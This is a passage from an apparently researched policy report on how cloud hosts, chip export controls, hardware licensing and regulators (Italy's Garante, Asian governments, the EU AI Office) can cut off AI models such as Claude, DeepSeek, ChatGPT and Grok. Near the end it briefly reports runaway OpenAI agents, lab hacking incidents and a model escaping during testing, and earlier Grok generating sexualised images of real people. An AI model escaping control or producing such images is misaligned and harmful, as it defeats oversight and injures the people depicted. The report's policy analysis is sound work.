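The group claimed credit for the cut-off, though TechYes quotes it as complaining that "the vast majority" of the contract was intact. IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* attributes the decision to outside journalism and the legal review rather than to internal criticism or whistle-blowing. The timing supports the role of journalism, since Microsoft had cleared the ministry in May despite the protests and reversed itself only after the reporters' investigation. But the reporters relied partly on leaked company documents and sources inside Microsoft, so insiders may have achieved more by talking to reporters than by occupying an office.

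The decision also cost Microsoft little money. It had expected the partnership to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years, which is less than 0.1 per cent of its revenue in that time. The case is therefore weak evidence of how a host would treat a customer it could not easily afford to lose.

Microsoft has since begun revising how it reviews national security contracts before signing them, and employees can now report concerns about the use of its technology anonymously. It is also looking at how it manages staff with foreign security clearances, who may know more about a customer's work than they can tell their managers. IHRB reports that the head of Microsoft Israel and senior staff in its governance department have left, and that the subsidiary now answers to Microsoft France.

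Lawfare described the episode as a private company using a "kill switch" on a state's surveillance programme. Microsoft cut off the unit's access to the services, but if the Guardian's sources are right, the unit could continue the programme by moving it to another host.

### The proposal to identify foreign customers

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any who rented computers to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. Commerce could then have restricted access for a particular customer or for customers in a particular country.

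The identity checks came from an order President Trump signed in January 2021, and the training reports came from President Biden's 2023 order on AI. Commerce had not issued a final rule when Biden left office in January 2025. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, which removed the basis for the training reports, but he left his own 2021 order in place.

The rule might have exposed a Chinese laboratory renting chips through a shell company. It would not have helped with Unit 8200, because Microsoft knew who its customer was but lacked information about how the unit was using its services. It also would not have helped Anthropic tell Americans from foreigners in June 2026, since verifying a firm's identity does not establish the nationality of each employee who uses the model.

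### Claude and DeepSeek

The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk gave the big cloud hosts, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, a reason to drop Claude. All three sell cloud services to the Pentagon, and if they had obeyed Pete Hegseth's call for a boycott, Anthropic would have lost most of its computing power.

The cloud hosts interpreted the designation more narrowly. In the first week of March 2026, each said its customers could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. Google signed a new hosting contract with Anthropic that month, and Amazon signed one in April. The hosts thus gave up the Pentagon's share of the business and greatly expanded the rest. Three months later, Amazon warned officials about Fable 5 but did not stop selling the model on its own initiative.

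Hosts were just as willing to offer a Chinese competitor's model. DeepSeek released its open-weight R1 model on 20 January 2025. Microsoft added it to its catalogue on 29 January, and Amazon made it available the next day. At the time, Microsoft was reportedly investigating whether people linked to DeepSeek had improperly taken data from OpenAI, Microsoft's partner.

Hosting R1 can reasonably be defended. A company that runs the model on its own servers does not send customers' data to China, whereas DeepSeek's app does, and Smith told senators in May 2025 that Microsoft's employees could not use the app. Refusing to host R1 would also have achieved little, since anyone could download it. Still, nine days left little time to study a new model, and a host that waited longer would have lost business to its rivals.

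### Investors, landlords and rivals

Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public has shown how closely it and its hosts depend on each other. It filed Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US securities regulator on 26 October and has amended it since. The newsletter writer Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, sets out the minimum it must pay each of the three large clouds, whether or not it uses the capacity:

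| Host | Signed | Minimum payment | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | March 2026 | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion |
| Amazon | April 2026 | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion |
| Microsoft | November 2025 | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion |

Sean calculates that Anthropic's minimum accounts for about 19 per cent of the future business Amazon's cloud division has under contract. Unit 8200 was never worth nearly as much to Microsoft. Anthropic can cancel the Amazon contract only if Amazon commits a serious breach and fails to fix it, so if Amazon wrongly refused to run Claude, Anthropic might be free to leave the deal.

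The hosts are also shareholders in Anthropic. Fortune (2026) named Amazon and Google as likely to be among the biggest winners when Anthropic goes public. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which committed to spend $30 billion on Azure, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. A host that refused to offer Claude would lose hosting fees and marketplace sales and reduce the value of its Anthropic shares. On the tests of independence and cost, the hosts therefore seem among the parties least suited to refusing.

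Anthropic could not replace all its hosts at once. In the first half of 2026 it spent $482 million on property and equipment, but it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, 2026). By the amendment of 10 November, its purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, came to $900.9 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026). Of the $895.4 billion total a week earlier, $213.8 billion was subject to conditions or termination rights (Radar Digital, *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments*, 2026).

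Anthropic uses several hosts to protect itself against losing any one of them. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* thinks this gives Anthropic more room for error than a smaller laboratory has, but distinguishes capacity under contract from capacity that already has power and permits. Software tuned for Amazon's Trainium chips also needs work before it runs well on Google's chips. If Amazon withdrew suddenly, Anthropic would probably have to ration Claude until it found replacements. Amazon therefore has something like a temporary veto, even though customers could still reach the model through Google and Microsoft.

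SpaceX could withdraw more easily. It rents computing power to Anthropic in a deal worth up to $45 billion, which either side can end on 90 days' notice, according to InterCapital. SpaceX also owns xAI, a competitor of Anthropic, so it might gain from a refusal in a way that Amazon would not. Refusing for that reason would be a commercial decision rather than a safety check, and Anthropic would have the notice period to move its work elsewhere.

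Other developers need an outside host less, or not at all. Google runs Gemini in its own data centres, so Gemini's developer is also its host. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic plans to set up its own data centres. This would weaken the cloud companies' power over Anthropic, but it would still depend on its suppliers of chips and electricity.

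The contracts may do more to discourage refusals by Anthropic itself. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that much of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who can cut their usage or leave at short notice, while its own bills are largely fixed. About $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026. The company told investors, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly". In April 2026 its managers could hold Mythos Preview back from general sale and lose only some revenue. A similar decision in 2027 would leave them paying for computers that the model was supposed to use.

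## Chip supply and the limits on Nvidia sales to China

The cloud companies that host frontier models buy their chips from very few suppliers. Since 2022 the US government has used this dependence to limit the computing power of Chinese developers. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, has opposed most of the limits, and since 2025 the Chinese government has also restricted what its companies may buy.

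### From ASML's machines to the data centre

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. Each costs well over $100 million, and ASML and its suppliers took decades to develop them. TSMC in Taiwan uses these machines to make most of the world's advanced AI chips. Samsung and Intel have comparable factories but fewer AI customers. A leading factory costs tens of billions of dollars, and a company needs years of practice to reduce the share of faulty chips, which favours the company already ahead.

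Nvidia designs its chips and pays TSMC to make them. AMD, Google, Amazon and China's Huawei design competing chips, but many developers have written their software for Nvidia's. AI processors also need fast memory beside them, which comes almost entirely from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Running the processors requires building a data centre with enough electricity. Nvidia (2026) warned investors in August that shortages of land, power or finance could delay its customers' projects. Only a few companies can build on the largest scale. The top five cloud companies would make nearly $800 billion of capital investments that year, according to Nvidia (2026).

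Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* calls this supply chain "a chokepoint governments can actually grip". The suppliers could in principle use this chokepoint too, but Nvidia has little reason to refuse an American developer. In August 2026 it agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of lease and power payments for a campus in Ohio where OpenAI will run Nvidia's chips. Nvidia might have to pay OpenAI's rent if OpenAI earned too little to do so. Nvidia also can't take back chips it has already sold.

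### How a shortage affects training and use

Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips working together for weeks or months. The chips constantly exchange results, so they need fast connections. Serving users, called inference, consists of many small, separate jobs. Each job needs only a few chips, and its speed often depends on how fast those chips can read their memory.

Suppose a developer expects to have 100,000 chips. It plans to use 60,000 of them for 100 days to train a new model, and the other 40,000 to serve its current model to 20 million people, or 500 people per chip. If only 70,000 chips arrive and the developer still uses 60,000 for training, it has 10,000 left for users and can serve 5 million people. If it keeps serving all 20 million people instead, it has 30,000 chips left for training, and training would take about 200 days.

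The shortage therefore either delays the new model or cuts 15 million people off from the current one, but the current model keeps running. Even 400 chips could serve 200,000 people. A military unit or a group of hackers might need even fewer, so a chip shortage is least effective against some of the most dangerous deployments.

### The 2022 controls and the H20

In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and connection speed, including Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions with slower connections. In October 2023 Commerce changed its limits to cover those too. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had about a seventh of the H100's processing power but slightly faster memory, so it was much better suited to running models for users than to training them.

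On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. Officials were concerned that the chip's fast connections made it useful in supercomputers, according to *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* (Nellis and Freifeld). The rule also covered AMD's MI308. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter, and took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase commitments it no longer needed (Nvidia, 2025).

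The administration changed course in July, as part of a trade truce with China. In August it announced that Nvidia and AMD could sell certain chips to approved Chinese buyers if the government received 15 per cent of the proceeds. Later that month, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said officials had not published a regulation to put this into effect (Fortune, 2025).

Nvidia earned only about $60 million from H20s under the new licences. The US had largely stopped blocking sales of the chip, but by then Beijing was limiting them by discouraging purchases. On 31 July China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, which the company denied.

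Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had long argued that American controls would help Chinese chipmakers grow and shut American companies out of the market, according to Fortune (2025). Beijing's behaviour fits this prediction, although Beijing was trying to reduce its dependence on foreign chips well before 2022. Huang also had a commercial interest in the argument. Customers with headquarters in China or Hong Kong accounted for 15 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in the first half of its 2026 financial year, and 7 per cent a year later.

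### The H200 and China's import limits

On 8 December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell a far more powerful chip, the H200, to "approved customers" in China, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The decision followed months of lobbying by Huang. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the bureau's presumption against licensing such sales with case-by-case review.

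The rule has several conditions. Nvidia has to certify that the exports will not delay American orders, and it may not ship more than half as many units of a chip to China as it has shipped for use in the US. An independent American laboratory has to test a sample from each shipment. The Chinese buyer has to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and the application must list remote users from China, Russia and six other places.

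The government also found a firmer way to collect its share, through a tariff. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but licence applications to send the chips to China from outside the US still face a presumption of refusal (Covington, 2026). Nvidia therefore has to bring them to the US for testing, and a 25 per cent tariff applies when they arrive. The government probably chose this roundabout design because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

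By May 2026 the US government had cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy H200s, but Beijing had not formally approved the imports (MLex's *Nvidia excludes China data center revenue from outlook amid H200 delay* (2026)). In July Chinese officials reportedly told companies they could buy limited quantities for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 chips in total, and should prioritize Chinese processors for serving users. This division makes sense for a government building up its own chip industry, because Chinese chips are further behind for training than for serving users.

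About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in early November, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. The stockpile figure comes from two anonymous sources and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, which show $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter to 25 October. For 600,000 chips, that would be $4,000 each, far below the price of an H200. Nvidia may have sold many of the chips at other times or to intermediaries, or the estimate may be too high.

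On 17 November Kress, by then interim chief executive, said Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China and had left them out of its forecast. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. The import limits could explain the halt, since Nvidia has little reason to add to a stockpile that Beijing won't let in. But American politics had also changed that week. Huang had just resigned over his ties to a Chinese executive, and Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

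In late 2026, a Chinese developer could buy an H200 only if two governments gave permission and Nvidia resumed shipments. The halt cost Nvidia relatively little, because $2.4 billion was about 2 per cent of the $108 billion in revenue it had forecast for the quarter. Chinese companies were also buying weaker chips that the rules allow. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million units of one Nvidia graphics card.

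### TSMC and a customer linked to Huawei

TSMC cut off a customer in 2024. Since 2020, the US had barred TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei without a licence, even in Taiwan, because its factories use American technology. That October, the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a TSMC-made chip inside. The chip matched one TSMC had produced for Sophgo, a Chinese design company. TSMC stopped shipments to Sophgo and informed the US government. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei.

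TSMC acted quickly once it knew, but it had already made many chips. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, later estimated that more than 2 million reached Huawei. TSMC had good reason to act, since American penalties for breaking export rules can reach twice the value of the sales. Reuters reported in April 2025 that the company might have to pay $1 billion or more.

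The US government then made it harder for chip manufacturers to claim ignorance. In November 2024 it ordered TSMC to stop supplying Chinese customers with certain advanced chips used for AI. A January 2025 rule required manufacturers to presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is a restricted data centre chip. In November 2026 the Commerce Department narrowed the ways to rebut that presumption, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

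### Smuggled and rented chips

Chinese developers can get around the controls by smuggling chips in or renting them abroad. The Center for a New American Security, another think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Prices suggest that smuggling has not ended the shortage. By October 2026 sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier.

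Renting chips was often legal because the controls applied to shipping them, not to using them over the internet. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, rents Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese companies, and American investigators suspect it of also diverting chips to China. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Like TSMC, Nvidia refused to supply a customer only once it faced legal trouble.

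Jensen Huang attended a private dinner in May 2025 with Alice Huang, who used to lead Megaspeed and is not related to him (BNN Bloomberg's *How Nvidia’s Jensen Huang got entangled* (2026)). He resigned on 12 November 2026. Days later, the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access, which took effect on 19 November.

Under the rule, anyone supplying advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips are for a data centre providing "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold for "significant" is equivalent to roughly 760 H200s, counted across all the data centres an operator has linked together. Most sales of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too.

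A Chinese company could apparently still rent 700 H200s from each of ten unconnected operators. That would be a poor way to train a frontier model, because the chips would be too far apart, but it would work well for serving users.

The Commerce Department seems to have issued the remote-access rule reluctantly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, had just accused Commerce of acting too late against Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. Officials who can block chip sales may therefore choose not to, for reasons unrelated to the models the chips will run.

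### Have the limits delayed Chinese models?

DeepSeek is the best-known case. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. DeepSeek still built its R1 model, training the underlying model on about 2,000 H800s, the chips Nvidia designed to comply with the 2022 rules.

In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had postponed R1's successor because it could not complete training on Huawei's Ascend chips. The company went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's for serving. The Chinese authorities had encouraged it to try Huawei, so Beijing's and Washington's policies both contributed to the delay. The account relied on anonymous sources, and an earlier report had instead said that DeepSeek delayed the model because Liang was not satisfied with its performance.

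Comparisons between countries depend less on one company's troubles. The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023. The gap may have narrowed since then, because Kimi K3 came out only weeks after the American models it nearly matched.

Nobody knows how large the gap would have been without the controls. Chinese developers may also lag because they have less money, or keep up because they train their models on American models' answers. The chip limits have probably delayed them by some months, given the high prices and what Liang said. But the limits have not kept a frontier model from Chinese users for long, and many Chinese models are open-weight, so people elsewhere can run them on chips outside China.

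### Chips that check their location or need a licence

Some members of Congress want AI chips to report their location, which would make smuggling easier to detect. One method is to time a chip's reply to a trusted server. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond through optical fibre, so if the round trip between a server in Kuala Lumpur and a chip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away and cannot be in mainland China. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away, because the network may be busy. The check doesn't show which model the chip is running either, so it could not block a particular deployment.

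A stronger proposal is a chip that stops working unless someone regularly renews its licence. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) explores a version in which a separate security processor beside the AI chip could enforce agreed rules and prove what the chip had done. Whoever controlled the renewals could effectively veto the use of a data centre. But letting the licences lapse would stop every model running there, and the developer could move the model they objected to onto other chips.

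To stop one model, the security processor would have to recognise it, even after someone had modified or disguised it. The great majority of chips that could run the model would also need such a processor, and the millions already in use do not have one. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that someone would need many compromised chips to break rules on training, but only a few to break rules on deployment.

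The proposed factory checks would be more likely to detect a large batch of compromised devices than a small one. If inspectors examined one device in every thousand, they would have a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of finding at least one from a batch of 1,000 compromised devices, but only a 1 per cent chance if the batch contained ten. Ten chips will always be easier to hide than a training cluster, even with the proposal's other safeguards, such as chip tracking and random assignment of devices to customers.

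A government could also abuse the licences to shut down a rival country's computers. Nvidia argued in August 2025, after the Chinese regulator's accusations, that its chips should have no kill switches because hackers could exploit them. Nvidia has a commercial reason to say this, since it wants to keep its foreign customers, but a switch that can turn off a country's AI systems would be an obvious target. Aarne and Petrie suggest that countries could design and inspect the security processor together, but this would take far longer than most disputes over a release.

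A government can stop one closed model more simply by acting against its developer and hosts than by changing chips. Just Security proposes that regulators be able to test a model before release and pause its deployment, a power they could enforce in this way. In June 2026, Commerce got Fable 5 taken offline with only a letter.

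## Regulators that blocked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Grok

The Commerce Department was able to cut off Fable 5 for users everywhere with a letter because Anthropic is an American company. Most regulators that have blocked a chatbot faced a foreign developer and relied on privacy or internet laws that were not written for chatbots. They could usually keep the product from people in their own country, except those determined to reach it. None of them stopped it elsewhere, although the changes they demanded sometimes took effect in other countries too.

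### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023 the president of Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. An emergency procedure let him act alone, and the authority ratified the order on 8 April, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). He issued the order under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets national authorities limit or ban the processing of personal data. The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, and the company had 20 days to explain what it was doing to comply, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

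The Garante objected that OpenAI had not told people it was using their data and had no legal basis for training a model on it. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) records two further grounds. ChatGPT gave some false information about people, although the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate. OpenAI also had no filter to check users' ages, although the service was meant only for people over 13.

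The order formally restricted only the use of data. But OpenAI could not answer a question from someone in Italy without processing that person's data, so it blocked users in Italy.

On 11 April the Garante offered to suspend the order if OpenAI met a list of conditions by the end of the month. According to Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT*, the conditions covered information for the public, the rights of users and non-users, and the legal basis for processing. OpenAI had to publish a notice explaining how it used data for training, let people object to that use, and ask users to confirm their age. It could no longer cite its contract with users as the legal basis for training. OpenAI had until the autumn to introduce stricter age checks. ChatGPT returned on 28 April after an absence of about four weeks.

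OpenAI met these conditions by changing its website and its paperwork. It did not have to retrain the model, which had been trained on Italians' data. During the block, the model kept running in other countries, and people in Italy could still use Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on GPT-4.

The block was also easy to get round, so the authority had much less control over ChatGPT's users than over OpenAI. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days after the ban and then recovered, while the use of tools for bypassing censorship rose in Italy. The study can't show how many of the programmers used those tools, and some may have gone back to working without ChatGPT.

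Some of the changes also applied outside Italy. OpenAI gave everyone in Europe, including people who had never used ChatGPT, a form for objecting to the use of their data in training. That same week, it let users everywhere turn off their chat history. Mira Murati, then its chief technology officer, told Reuters that this feature came from months of earlier work, not from the ban. She had an incentive to say so, but the company could hardly have designed the feature from scratch in four weeks.

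### The fine that a court annulled

After further investigation, the Garante announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI in December 2024. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) called it the first GDPR fine over generative AI. OpenAI said the fine was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the period concerned. If so, that revenue was well under €1 million, and losing the Italian market for four weeks had cost the company very little.

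The Court of Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026. The fine had been the only final decision of its kind in Europe, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The judge did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) explains that the court decided the case entirely on jurisdiction.

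PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15m fine and it wasn't even close* attributes the ruling to a single procedural point. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority in the country where a company has its main European base leads any cross-border case. OpenAI had no such base in March 2023, so every national authority could act against it. It established one in Ireland in February 2024, nine months before the Garante's decision.

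The 2023 block had ended long before the ruling, but the ruling makes a long block harder to impose in future. The Garante could still take urgent measures of its own against a company based in Ireland. These normally lapse after three months unless other European authorities support them, but the 2023 block was shorter than that.

### Why DeepSeek was harder to bind

The Garante moved even faster against DeepSeek. On 28 January 2025, eight days after the release of the R1 model, it asked the two Chinese companies behind the chatbot what data they collected and where they stored it. They answered within two days that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. Garante Privacy's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) called the reply wholly insufficient and announced an immediate order barring the companies from processing Italian users' data.

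The GDPR covers firms anywhere in the world that offer services to people in the EU, so the companies behind DeepSeek were probably wrong about the law, though they were right that Italy had few ways to make them obey. DeepSeek had no office in Europe, so Italy's regulator, the Garante, had no local managers to summon and would have had to collect any fine in China. OpenAI, by contrast, had appointed a European representative by the time of the ChatGPT order and wanted to sell to European businesses.

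The companies had already removed DeepSeek's app from the Italian app stores themselves when the order came. The website was still reachable on 30 January, though DeepSeek was limiting new registrations, which it blamed on cyberattacks (Bird & Bird's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation*). People with existing accounts could keep using the service, according to Romano. The Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore later wrote that the authority's announcement that it "blocks" DeepSeek sounded optimistic in hindsight. By then the Garante was seeking help from Agcom, the communications regulator, or from parliament.

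A regulator in this position can turn to companies it does have power over. In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner reported DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as illegal content and asked them to consider removing it. Removal would have kept new users from installing the app, but not from opening the website. Italian companies could still run the open-weight R1 themselves or rent it from Microsoft or Amazon.

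South Korea had more success with DeepSeek, which suspended downloads there in February 2025 after the privacy regulator raised concerns, and restored them in late April with a revised privacy policy. The company had appointed a local representative a few days before the suspension. In January 2026 Italy's competition authority also closed a case against DeepSeek after the company promised to warn Italian users more clearly that its answers could be false. So DeepSeek would deal with foreign regulators when it chose to. The competition case suggests that Italians were still using the chatbot a year after the Garante had supposedly blocked it.

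### Grok's images of real people

Around the end of 2025, users of the social network X discovered that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, would edit photos of real women and children to show them in underwear or sexual poses. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. X first responded on 9 January 2026 by limiting Grok's image tools on the network to paying subscribers.

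Indonesia blocked Grok the next day and Malaysia the day after (Berry, 2026, *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images*). They were the first countries to do so, according to *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (Ng and Tarigan, 2026), and the Philippines followed within a week. The governments did not need xAI's cooperation, because they could order internet providers to stop resolving Grok's web addresses. Because the blocks worked this way, users could get around them by changing a setting to look up addresses through a foreign server, or by connecting through a virtual private network (VPN), as eWeek's *Grok AI Still Works in Indonesia and Malaysia Despite Ban* reported.

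On 14 January X announced that Grok's account on the network would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. This applied to all users in every country. A second change prevented users from generating new pictures of real people in underwear or similar clothing, but only in places where such images are illegal.

Malaysia restored access to Grok after nearly two weeks, according to The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026), and Indonesia after about three. The Indonesian ministry announced its decision on 1 February, although ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026) gives an earlier date. X had committed in writing to the ministry to improve the service and prevent misuse, and officials kept the option of suspending it again (RTHK's *Indonesia to restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot*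 (2026)). xAI promised the Philippines a local version with "total exclusion of pornographic content", according to Arab News' *Indonesia says it will restore access to Musk’s Grok chatbot*.

The Asian blocks were probably not the only reason for the worldwide change. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, had opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January, and California's attorney general announced one on the 14th. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue and, in serious cases, ask a court to order a site blocked. Britain and California also matter more to X's business than Malaysia does. Because so many officials acted in the same week, people outside the company can't tell whose pressure had the most effect.

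Neither Britain nor the EU blocked Grok. Ofcom could investigate X as a social network, but said in February that the law did not let it investigate the creation of illegal images in the separate Grok app. Britain's data protection regulator opened its own investigation that month. The European Commission had opened a case in late January under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. An earlier Commission case against X took almost two years to reach its first fine. A slower process gives a company the chance to answer the evidence before a large fine, but is less useful to people whose pictures are already circulating.

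The worldwide change was also incomplete. When Reuters reporters tested Grok after the announcement, it still produced sexualised images for most of their requests, even when they said the person had not consented. The EU has since banned AI systems that generate non-consensual explicit images or child sexual abuse material, with effect from 2 December 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

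### The EU's power to recall a model

The privacy authorities and internet regulators acted on what a service did with data or images. The EU's AI Act also covers the model itself. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. Developers of the most advanced models have extra duties, including assessing and reducing "systemic" risks, roughly those of large-scale harm across the EU.

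The European Commission normally begins with informal talks. Its publication *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these the "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where talks are not enough. Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission can then request documents and information by a deadline. If the answers are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it demand access to the model and evaluate it.

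Article 93 contains the strongest measures. If an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can request safeguards. It can also request that the developer restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. The clause on recalls does not repeat the evaluation requirement, so a recall only has to be "necessary and appropriate". A developer can avoid these measures by offering commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

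The power is stronger than the word "request" suggests, because Article 101 allows a developer that does not comply to be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €30 billion, a tenth of it earned in the EU, the largest possible fine would be €900 million, or less than four months of its European revenue. A company willing to pay the fine could afford to ignore one request, though probably not the further penalties and lawsuits that would follow.

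The Commission can act faster under the procedural rules it adopted in July 2026. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows it to order interim measures in urgent cases, including "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". The Commission needs only initial evidence of a breach and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. This power comes closest to a formal veto before release. The Commission may also hear of a model early enough to use this power, because a developer that realises its next model will fall into the most advanced class has to report it.

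A developer would probably challenge such an order. The parts of the AI Act that the regulation cites let the Commission set the arrangements for evaluations and fines, and lawyers could argue that banning a model goes beyond those arrangements. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model, and no court has ruled on the question.

### What the Commission has used so far

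The Commission has used the power to request information, and there is no public sign that it has formally used the others.

| Power | Known use by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Request documents and information | Yes, since 24 August |
| Evaluate a model and demand access | None |
| Request safeguards, restriction, withdrawal or recall | None |
| Order interim measures | None |
| Fine a developer | None |

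The AI Office sent its first formal requests three weeks after its powers took effect (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Some concerned security, outside testing and how developers monitor the use of their models. More than 30 companies also received questions about copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

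On 11 September, when a reporter asked about OpenAI's runaway agents, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not publicly linked a recall to specific incidents before. The day before, the EU's cybersecurity agency had been testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra. The agency is separate from the Commission, and its tests do not appear to be an evaluation under the AI Act.

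By mid-October the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's hacking incidents, after finding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient (Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026)). In November it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, also describes an open letter from civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament, urging the EU to proceed to evaluations, market removal and fines. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, and formal investigations could open that month, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

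Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. A company could argue that the rules apply to models on the European market, not to tests in an American laboratory. The Commission could reasonably reply that the Act requires developers to deal with systemic risks arising from a model's development as well as its release. But withdrawing a model from European customers would not stop its developer from testing it in California.

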